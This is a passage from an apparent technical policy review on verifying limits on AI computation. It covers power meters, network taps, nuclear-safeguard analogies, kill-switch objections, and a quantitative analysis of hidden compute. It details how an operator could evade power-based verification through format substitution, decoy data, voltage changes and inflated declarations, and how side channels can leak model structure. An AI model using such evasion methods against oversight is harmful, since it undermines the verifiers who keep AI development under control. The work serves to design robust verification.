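The operator has good reason to worry that the verifier's meter might contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design. The operator could scan the devices before installation and take apart a random sample. Keeping the meters off the internet would prevent them from sending out data unnoticed and prevent the verifier from sending a command to all of them at once.

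The verifier would put the meters in tamper-evident housings and regularly inspect a random sample. Inspectors would also look for power cables that bypass the meters and for unmetered generators. They could check the readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

Cankaya doubts that seals are enough against a state and wants continuous physical monitoring. Cameras, sensors or guards would watch the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters. Inspection teams would include people of diverse backgrounds who monitor one another, so that bribing one would achieve little.

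The meter needs some electronics to turn the coil's voltage into numbers, so anyone who distrusts chips has the same reason to distrust the meter. For network devices, Cankaya proposes that both sides inspect only the simple analogue parts, such as optical splitters made of fused glass, and that each side process a copy of the signal on its own electronics. This would probably work for power meters too, because both sides can inspect a coil, which contains no logic, and each could record its signal separately.

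Such detailed recordings could expose trade secrets. At 39,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, the 29,000 coils would also produce nearly 200 terabytes a day. Both are reasons to analyse the recordings on site and send out only the conclusions. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs at the data centre, with the owner present.

Cankaya thinks the equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, says rules on data-centre AI could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One of its schemes combines purpose-built devices at each site with a data centre that all parties have checked. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

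### Network taps and repeated work

Cankaya's system actually contains no power meters. Its analogue sensors listen for radio or sound signals that an operator might use to smuggle data past the monitoring equipment. The evidence about computing comes from network taps:

1. A tap copies all the data that passes between a group of servers and the outside. It computes a hash of each batch, a short code from which nobody can recover the data.
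2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive them. The operator checks them against its own copy of the data to make sure that the tap has revealed nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into an isolated set of computers on the site.
4. Computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. They release a verdict only if they agree.

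Random checks become effective quickly. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, however large the data centre is. Cankaya argues that such odds deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single discovery would expose it. However, some mismatches will come from faulty equipment, so the parties also need to agree on a way to investigate them without assuming guilt.

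Taps reveal much more than power readings do. Cankaya considers totals such as the number of operations in a training run too coarse to verify most of the rules that states might want, for example a ban on using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The draft therefore supports devices owned by the verifier in general, but gives little support to power meters.

Power meters could still help. Like Shavit's method, repeating a sample of the declared work can't rule out undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues combine it with meters that put an upper bound on how much undeclared work there could be. A power meter might also expose a failure of the taps. If the taps record almost no traffic while the processors draw full power, the operator would need to explain the mismatch.

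Training is also harder to tap than inference. A small group of servers can answer a customer's question, and a tap on the group's outside connection captures both the question and the answer. Processors that train a model together exchange far more data, over much faster links. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A power meter taking 39,000 samples a second produces less than a millionth as much data.

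### Electricity bills and nuclear inspections

Electricity companies already depend on meters on the customer's premises, where the customer has the opportunity and a reason to make them read low. Legal metrology, the law governing measurements used in trade, makes this workable. Typically, an official body approves the meter's design, a laboratory checks its accuracy, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. Customers who doubt a reading can ask for a test. A treaty could copy this procedure, particularly the approval of a single design before anyone installs it.

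However, billing only requires a total, because the electricity company doesn't need to know what the electricity was for. The company can also tolerate some theft because it only loses money, whereas the same percentage of a large data centre's computing might be enough to train a forbidden model. The bigger difference is that the state normally backs the office that approves and tests the meters. In a treaty, the state may be cheating, so the other side can't rely on that office.

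Nuclear safeguards are designed for this kind of distrust. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors seal containers and leave cameras and radiation detectors running between visits. Many of the precautions that Baker and colleagues propose come from this work, including tamper-evident cameras, logs that inspectors read on site, and the owner's right to examine a sample of the devices. The IAEA also checks plants for hidden rooms and pipes during construction, and inspectors could check new data centres for hidden rooms and cables in the same way.

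A failed power meter is harder to make up for than a failed nuclear monitor. If someone breaks a seal on a container of plutonium, inspectors can measure the plutonium again, but they can't go back and measure the electricity that a data centre used last night. As with a chip that doesn't report, the verifier would have to assume that the data centre ran at full speed or look for other evidence. Nuclear material also gives off radiation that identifies it, whereas permitted and forbidden training runs can draw power in much the same way.

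Even with all this equipment, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Its mandatory inspections also apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty would require those two countries to admit inspectors to the data centres they most want to keep private.

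## The case against relying on power and chip controls

Sceptics doubt that meters and chip controls would reveal enough to justify the risks, even if both countries let the inspectors in. Mueller makes the broadest objection, and Ansari calls Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. Most critics attack only part of the scheme, and some of the best objections come from researchers who want verification to succeed.

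### Heavy loads that aren't AI

Climate models, molecular simulations and financial models could look like AI training on a power meter, according to Ansari. A climate model, for example, can occupy thousands of processors for weeks and draw heavy, steady power throughout. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection misclassifies other work as training, and argued that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on power readings.

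Researchers have since begun to measure false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp included 25 non-AI workloads in their tests on a single processor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power consumption of whole data centres and set its detector to fixed false-alarm rates of 1% or less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took measurements from a real processor and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. None of these studies tested a working data centre with a normal mix of customers, so the objection still applies to general-purpose supercomputers and large clouds. It matters less at a site that runs only AI, where the verifier already knows the load is AI and wants to identify which kind.

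If cheating is rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 clusters, five of which hide training, with a detector that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The verifier gets about 15 alarms, and about ten of them are false.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence. However, if the parties get used to dismissing alarms as faults, a cheater can pass off a violation as a fault too. Cankaya therefore proposes an investigation procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the alarm to error or malice. A climate institute could presumably clear itself early by showing its code,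 but disclosure would do much more harm to a company training a secret model.

### Back doors and kill switches

A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a processor the company had developed to comply with American export rules. Washington had lifted a ban on selling the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the security risks and submit proof. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed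 "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" in Nvidia's chips.

The regulator didn't name the experts, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. But the regulator also cited the American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, whose bill, the Chip Security Act, had made no progress in Congress at that point. The proposal alone made a foreign buyer more suspicious of chips already on sale.

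Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes kill switches even where governments have good intentions. It argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers would look for. The same processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so the damage could go far beyond AI companies. Nvidia also points to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain the keys to read messages encrypted with it. Researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system, and the existence of government access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia accepts monitoring software if the user knows about it and consents.

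Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. The Clipper comparison is still fair for a remote off switch, because anyone who obtained the authority to use it could disable a great many chips, but it fits a published meter less well. Nvidia also later required some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which suggests that it is flexible about its own condition of user consent.

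In the Tech Policy Press article *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that the Chip Security Act would make law-abiding American companies pay for unproven tracking systems and spend time reporting false positives, while smugglers kept using shell companies and resellers in third countries. He also thinks tracking is infeasible at scale and would expose sensitive locations to attackers.

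The claim of infeasibility looks too strong. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that checking location by signal delay would take several dozen landmark servers and cost under $1 million over several years. Hoefer's point about the burden is stronger, and it also applies to power meters, because only operators who let the verifier in will have a meter.

### Does a read-only meter avoid the problem?

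Defenders of metering can reply that a meter only takes readings, so it can't disable anything. This is true of a coil around a power cable, which has no connection to the processor's circuits and can't be used to send a command or cut the supply. A shunt is slightly riskier, because the current flows through it and a broken one could interrupt the power.

The reply is much weaker inside the chip, because the same counter can serve as both a meter and an off switch. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block keeps a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and stops the circuits it controls when the allowance reaches zero. Kulp and colleagues at RAND considered adapting the existing performance counters in Nvidia's H100, with extra logic to set a maximum under a licence. In their licensing scheme, a chip would fall to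 1% of its normal performance if its licence expired.

The buyer of a chip with a reporting counter has reason to ask whether a firmware update could make the counter limit the chip's use. The designer could leave out every circuit through which the counter might affect the processor, but the buyer would have to verify that, and rival states can't easily verify each other's advanced chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This would protect a state from a single hostile government, but a coalition could still approve action against it.

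The Chinese regulator objected to tracking as well as shutdown, so a meter that could never disable a chip would address only part of its complaint. Governments can also act on a reading without touching the hardware, for example by stopping further sales. Reuel and colleagues warn that monitoring hardware meant for the largest developers could be used to surveil legitimate users. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down their reactors remotely. An external meter under a treaty could follow that model, but a counter that one country's industry designs and controls would have trouble doing so.

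### What the readings give away

Readings detailed enough to identify a workload may also reveal trade secrets. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, by Maia, Xiao and colleagues, showed how to recover the structure of neural networks from magnetic signals, and later researchers have needed less access to do the same.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who is a cloud customer sharing a processor with the victim and can read its built-in power and temperature sensors without special permissions. They took seven readings a second for two minutes while language and vision models ran on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre processor, and trained a program to recognise the patterns. The program identified a model's family more than 89% of the time on average and classified details such as the number of layers without error. It had seen these models before,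 so an unpublished frontier model would probably be harder to identify.

Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should disable telemetry in sensitive uses, including confidential computing. This advice is a problem for metering inside the chip, because a verifier wants signed readings taken in the chip's most secure mode, confidential computing.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues used their ModelSpy system to pick up radio emissions from five high-end consumer processors at distances of up to six metres, even through walls, and estimated details of the structure of the models running on them with 94% accuracy. A data centre would be a harder target because thousands of processors emit signals at once. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that recovered a model's parameters or reconstructed users' text, which would be more damaging than learning its structure.

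Spies can exploit such emissions whether or not a treaty exists. Metering would add a permanent sensor in the best position to detect them, owned by someone who may work for a rival.

The proposed safeguard is to analyse the recordings on site and send out only the conclusions. Cankaya would keep confidential data in the building even if it were encrypted.

This works well until there is an alarm. A verdict alone then settles very little, so the verifier will ask to see more, and operators may suspect that a rival wants alarms in order to get that access. The verifier could also choose a less revealing instrument, such as a meter for the whole building. Because it measures the combined power draw of thousands of processors, it would reveal little about a model's layers, but a rival might still learn when a large training run began and roughly how big it was.

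### Limits that drift and hardware that isn't ready

The savings from better algorithms and more efficient chips multiply. Suppose algorithms halve the required operations every year and chips halve the energy per operation every two years. After four years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take a sixteenth as many, each using a quarter of the energy. In the earlier example, energy use would fall from 97 gigawatt-hours to about 1.5, and the load from 40 megawatts to about 600 kilowatts. These rates are assumptions, but progress at roughly this speed would make a fixed limit obsolete within a few years.

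Developers can also get around a training limit without waiting for progress. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on several ways to do this. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one below the limit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and letting a finished model work longer on each question improves its answers with no further training. New York's law covers some distillation, but a verifier can't use a power meter to find out where a model's training data came from.

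Lowering the limit every year would keep up with efficiency gains for a while, but Puri, whom Ansari also cites, objects that limits low enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. So a power limit can't permanently keep a particular ability out of reach. The same problem affects every rule based on computation, including those that rely on developers' own reports. A power limit can still help a regulator follow the leading developers, who have so far used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save electricity.

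Ansari's readiness assessment is a stronger argument against metering inside the chip in particular. "Near-term" below means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspections | Deployable now |
| Building power meters | Deployable now for large loads, near-term for identifying AI |
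| Chip registries | Near-term |
| Operation counters in chips | Needs research |
| flexHEG | Needs research |
| Records that prove how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Training that starts only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

A treaty would depend most on the mechanisms in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the counter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If companies started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, which would leave the few companies that now dominate the industry less able to make the counter universal.

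The counter itself might take up little of the chip. Ansari reports that 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but considers the design too small to include proper protection against physical attacks. Nobody has published an estimate of how much flexHEG would slow a chip by passing all its traffic through a second processor. For measurements taken outside the chip, the main cost may be staff, since Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would have to monitor its probes on site, probably continuously.

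### What critics would use instead

Hoefer would rather have governments watch who acquires advanced chips and how they use them. He recommends stricter checks on customers and resellers, better monitoring of cloud infrastructure, and diplomacy with the countries through which smugglers move chips. Other alternatives come from people who also support metering. Heim, for instance, co-wrote both the main proposal for oversight through cloud providers and the six-layer plan of Baker and colleagues.

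Cloud companies already record which processors each customer rents and for how long, along with power draw and network use. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues (2024) rate collecting this information as "highly feasible", and providers can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. But a provider sees only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no provider to report it. A provider might also have reasons to hide a job. A meter owned by the regulator would give an independent total to compare with the billing records. If customers paid for half the available chip-hours while the processors drew nearly full power all month, the provider would have to explain the unbilled use.

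Chip registries would track each advanced processor from the factory to its destruction. They are practical because few factories can make such chips. Ansari puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023 for chips in the 14-nanometre class and below. A registry records who should have a chip but not whether the chip is running, and it can't list chips made or imported in secret. Suppose a building has 10,000 registered chips that should draw at most 14 megawatts, including cooling, and the meter shows 20 megawatts. The owner may have an inefficient cooling system or several thousand unregistered chips, and an inspector can find out which.

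Inspectors can count machines, open cabinets and question staff without new technology. But they can't be everywhere, and an operator can stop a forbidden job before they arrive. Meters that run between visits would help inspectors decide where to go and which periods to ask about.

Auditors can examine code, data and training records, none of which a power meter reveals. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes independent auditing of AI as beginning to emerge, with developers working alongside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues, cited by Ansari, judge that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring, aren't yet feasible. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a study by Scher of more than 20 ways to check compliance with limits on research rather than computing, including international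 search warrants and reviews of training code. Auditors can't easily tell whether the records they see are complete, but a meter would give them an estimate of the total computing that the records should account for.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which may be what the verifier most wants to know. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but a government can suppress or discredit the people who come forward. If an engineer reports that a secret training run took place in March, power records from that month could independently support the claim or give the verifier a reason to doubt it.

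## How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

The earlier example of 29,000 chips assumed that every operation uses 3.5 picojoules. If that were always true, a verifier could calculate the covert compute (the computation an operator runs but doesn't declare) by dividing the metered energy by 3.5 picojoules and subtracting the declared operations. Baker and colleagues proposed that the verifier instead adjust the energy per operation from moment to moment, using other measurements such as the chip's temperature. But they warned that even then there is "no simple way to deduce" how fast a chip is computing.

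In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's A100, the data-centre processor that preceded the H100, to calculate how much work an operator could hide without making the power reading look suspicious. In the worst case, the hidden work is 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared number format. Further checks and assumptions reduce the figure to 0.059, but some of those checks don't exist yet.

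### Why one reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the machine draws regardless of how much it computes, for example through leakage currents and fans. Suppose the meter reads 300 watts and the overhead is 80 watts. The other 220 watts can power 100 trillion operations per second if each operation uses 2.2 picojoules, or 200 trillion if each uses 1.1 picojoules. Measuring for longer doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it only averages out random errors in the meter, and the true power is the same in both.

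Most of the energy goes into switching transistors, and four things determine how much switching an operation takes and what it costs:

energy per operation ≈ format × data values × memory use × voltage²

Each term on the right stands for a multiplying factor. Multiplying 32-bit numbers uses more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit numbers. Data values matter because a circuit that receives the same bits repeatedly switches less than one whose input keeps changing. Fetching numbers from distant memory takes additional energy, and a higher voltage increases the energy used by every switch. Clock speed isn't in the formula because a slower clock only spreads the same switching over more time, but faster clocks indirectly increase energy use because they need a higher voltage. The operator controls all four factors, and a power meter doesn't measure them separately.

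Kimpson and colleagues measured three of the factors by running a matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI work, in all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Each multiplication used the same number of operations.

| Factor | Cheapest and most expensive cases | Ratio of energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers; 32-bit floating point | 13.5 |
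| Data values | All zeros; patterns that keep the bits changing | 1.88 |
| Memory use | Data reused from on-chip memory; data fetched afresh | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 10% below normal; about 10% above | About 1.5 (an assumption) |

The three measured ratios multiply to 26.5. Across the 60 combinations, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a ratio of 24.8, so treating the factors as independent works well.

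Other researchers have confirmed that a GPU's power draw depends on the data values it processes. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, changed an A100's power by up to 38% by varying the inputs to a multiplication of fixed size, and found the same trends on the older V100 and the newer H100. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues in which an A100 drew 67% more power for random numbers than for fixed ones.

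The memory ratio is small because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect the ratio to be much larger for work that spends most of its time waiting for memory, including the stage of inference in which a language model produces its answer.

They couldn't measure the voltage effect because the cluster they used didn't let them set the clock speed, but an operator who owns the machines can set it. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD let users set the clock speed but not the voltage directly. The assumed ratio of 1.5 looks reasonable. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that lowering an A100's power limit from 250 to 150 watts cut inference energy by about a third, so the same job took about 1.5 times as much energy at the higher limit.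 But that comparison includes overhead, so it doesn't isolate the energy used per operation.

### Spare energy and spare time

A verifier who can't check the number format learns very little from the meter. An operator that declared work in 32-bit floating point but ran it as 8-bit integers could save up to 18.7 picojoules per operation, enough to run about 37 hidden operations at the lowest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured. They therefore assume that the verifier can confirm the declared format by some other means.

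Even a correct 32-bit result doesn't prove that the chip did 32-bit arithmetic. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes software for Nvidia's GB200 that imitates 32-bit multiplication using 16-bit arithmetic. The software is about 40% more power-efficient for large matrices, and users can turn it on by changing one setting.

In the main case, the operator declares work in 16-bit floating point (fp16) and hides work in 8-bit integers (int8). An fp16 operation on the A100 uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. The verifier doesn't know the data, so it has to accept any total up to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, because an honest operator could have used that much. If the declared work used only 1.10 picojoules per operation, the operator can use the difference for hidden work.

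Overhead also leaves spare energy that hidden computation could use. The idle chip drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widens the gap between these figures to 41.2 watts. The verifier has to allow for the high figure even if the true overhead is low.

To measure the energy used by a hidden operation, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed amount of declared work within a ten-second window and added varying amounts of int8 work on zeros. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules per added operation, and they use the lower confidence limit of 0.51. The slope is the right measure because the chip would have drawn its idle power anyway. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the energy per hidden operation by about 50%.

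Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Let h be the share of the chip's fp16 capacity that the declared work uses, which leaves at most 1 − h of the time for anything else. The two limits on hidden work, as fractions of the chip's fp16 capacity, are:

energy limit = s × h + b

time limit = γ × (1 − h)

Here s is the number of hidden operations that the operator can afford for each declared one, b is the hidden work that the uncertain overhead can pay for, and γ (gamma) is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. The smaller limit applies, and Kimpson and colleagues call it β (beta). More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time, so β is largest where the two limits are equal:

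β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

For the A100:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion operations per second) = 0.26
- γ = 624 trillion / 312 trillion = 2, using Nvidia's published peak speeds for int8 and fp16
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

This worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second on average. The verifier must allow 287 watts for this work, but the operator might need only 144. The difference of 143 watts, plus 41 watts of overhead, is enough power for about 361 trillion int8 operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's fp16 capacity of 312 trillion. The time limit is also 361 trillion, because the chip can average that many int8 operations per second if it spends the remaining 58% of its time on them.

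The hidden work can exceed the chip's full fp16 capacity because int8 operations are faster and simpler. A legal threshold can still cover int8 operations. Executive Order 14110, while it was in force, counted both integer and floating-point operations. If the hidden work also has to be in fp16, the worst case falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think this lower figure applies to secret training of a leading model, since they don't consider int8 viable for it. The figure wouldn't apply to hidden inference, which often uses narrower formats.

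### What a constructed schedule hid

The 1.16 is an upper bound, and it assumes the operator can minimize overhead and the energy used by declared and hidden work all at once. Kimpson and colleagues also looked for a lower bound by constructing schedules that would pass the energy test. They compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same number of declared operations. The honest run used data that took more energy to process. The cheating run used data that took less, and used the saved energy for int8 work. It passed if it used no more energy than the honest run's average plus three standard deviations.

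The most computation they could hide this way was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when the declared work used 21.6% of it. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of use. The largest amount this test could miss on an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The schedules fell short partly because the chip never reached its published speeds. It ran at 247 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 308 trillion in int8, so int8 was only 1.25 times as fast. With these speeds, the formula gives 0.91. A more skilled operator would probably get closer to the published speeds.

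The upper bound also depends on both declared and hidden operations multiplying zeros, which takes the least energy but is of little use to anyone. In the experiments, operations on realistic data used about as much energy as operations on the most energy-intensive patterns. An operator whose declared work is genuine would therefore have little to gain from low-energy data, and one that wanted the full energy saving would have to devote 42% of the chip's capacity to a decoy.

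The 1.16 figure isn't a firm ceiling for an operator that can set its own clock speed, because a lower voltage saves energy on genuine work too. Kimpson and colleagues' chip ran at between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz when they measured the energy used by declared work, and at between 1,275 and 1,410 when they measured the energy used by a hidden operation. In *GreenLLM* (2025), an A100 running a language model used the least energy at roughly 900 to 1,000 megahertz. If a lower voltage cut the energy of the least energy-intensive operations by a factor of 1.5, the formula would give about 1.5 instead of 1.16. This overstates the advantage, since the work would take almost 50% longer at 950 megahertz than at 1,410.

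### What each further check contributes

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how the worst case falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row in the table also includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | What changes in the formula | Hidden work the reading can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and a check of the declared format | Starting point | 1.16 |
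| Re-execution of the declared work at a known clock speed and memory use | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Assumption that hidden work costs at least as much as a measured language-model layer | Price of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| Assumption that the chip stays warm with its data loaded | Uncertainty in overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

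In re-execution, the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware, using the operator's actual data, and measures the energy. It therefore no longer has to allow for the most energy-intensive data possible. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, and on that basis Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap between machines of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They didn't test other chip models. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, the result would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

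The gain almost disappears if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. The operator may have run the work at a different voltage, which brings back the factor of 1.5 and leaves the worst case at about 1. To find out the clock speed, the verifier could have the chip sign its own clock readings, have the site lock its clocks, or use an antenna beside the rack to pick up the chip's radio emissions, which depend on its clock. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these deployable today. Signed readings would make the outside meter depend on a root of trust in the chip, which the meter's supporters had hoped to avoid. The antenna looks more attractive for rival states.

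A more basic reason for re-execution is that all these figures assume the declared work ran. If it didn't, the operator could use the full 287 watts for hidden work as well as the 41 watts of overhead, enough to run int8 operations all the time. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate a declaration. An operator could claim the same job twice, submit code containing calculations that it never ran, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less computation. They suggest looking for duplicates, inspecting the code, and demanding intermediate results as well as the output. They think the calculations that never ran would be the hardest to catch.

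Training also makes the operations harder to count. Developers often recalculate intermediate results because that is faster than storing and retrieving them. These repeated operations use electricity, but a count based on the model's design leaves them out. An operator could therefore hide other computation by overstating how much it recalculated. Baker and colleagues would limit how many operations the hardware may perform for each one the model strictly needs, but a limit that allowed no repetition would make honest training considerably less efficient.

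Rounding errors may now help the verifier check inference, though they were long an obstacle to exact re-execution. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated inference on Nvidia chips and got results identical to the last bit in most cases. The verifier has to know the type of chip, the software versions and the batch size, which is how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya also reproduced the results of four chip types using software on an ordinary processor. The number format affects rounding more than almost anything else, so an exact match could also confirm the format, a check that the 1.16 figure depends on.

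An undeclared request added to a batch usually changes the rounding too, but it often had no detectable effect when the chip was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The experiments also covered only inference. The software reproduction checks an answer but doesn't measure the energy used to produce it, so the verifier still needs a real chip for that measurement.

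Rival states would have to agree on where to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally reveal only whether the repeated work matches the declaration. They warn that in some futures the data and models involved could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

The third row of the table shows the largest improvement, but it depends on an assumption about how much energy the cheater's hidden work uses. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, converted most of its arithmetic to int8, and ran it on real text. Two versions of the test used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per added operation, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy, and an operator might find some that uses less. Without re-execution, the same assumption gives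 about 0.40 by their formula, so the low figures in the table require both the assumption and re-execution.

In the last row, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. A trusted on-site sensor that measured the overhead directly would cut the final figure from 0.059 to 0.030.

### From one A100 to a data centre

Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the A100's own energy counter. This was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating, but *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the power sensor in the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time. It isn't documented whether the energy counter has the same gaps. The calculation by Kimpson and colleagues also assumes that the verifier's meter is perfect and that the operator can't tamper with it. A real outside meter would include losses in the power supply, and possibly cooling, which would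 make the overhead more uncertain and leave more room for hidden work.

Newer chips support narrower formats. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), Nvidia's B200 performed 7,700 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format and 1,926 trillion in a 16-bit one, so γ would be about 4. With the A100's other values, this raises β* to 1.56. The energy figures would change too, but nobody has measured them for this purpose. One hint comes from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), where a related chip drew about 17 watts in a 4-bit test and 46 watts in an 8-bit one.

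The pattern of power over time might narrow the range, because real chips can't change speed or power arbitrarily and a verifier who modelled those limits could rule out some schedules. Without those limits, the pattern would add no information beyond the total, since the energy used per operation could change at any moment. Recognising the kind of work from the pattern of a chip's current, as Kimpson did with an H200, is a separate problem.

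There is no formula yet for a building full of chips, where the operator can also choose which machine does what. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. For a given power reading, the first could have done 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, and the second could have done 200 of type A or 100 of type B. The operator declares 100 type A operations on the first and 100 type B on the second, but runs 200 type B on the first and 200 type A on the second. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only declarations that assign each type of work to the server that does it efficiently.

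The 29,000-chip cluster gives a rough idea of what these fractions would mean under the legal thresholds. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second in the declared format, the cluster's capacity over 100 days is 2.5×10^26 operations. Applying the A100 results to it, purely as an illustration, gives:

| Fraction of capacity | Hidden operations over 100 days |
|---|---|
| 1.16 (meter and format check) | 2.9×10^26 |
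| 0.41 (constructed schedule) | 1.0×10^26 |
| 0.34 (with re-execution at a known clock speed) | 8.5×10^25 |
| 0.059 (all checks and assumptions) | 1.5×10^25 |

With only the meter and the format check, the verifier couldn't rule out a hidden training run well above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Re-execution at a known clock speed would reduce the amount of computation that could be hidden to just below that threshold. Even the lowest figure in the table is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the amount that could be hidden grows with the size of the cluster and the length of the period. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations over 100 days, every check and assumption in the table would have to hold, and the cluster would have to have fewer than about 20,000 chips.

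## Telling training from other work on a single processor

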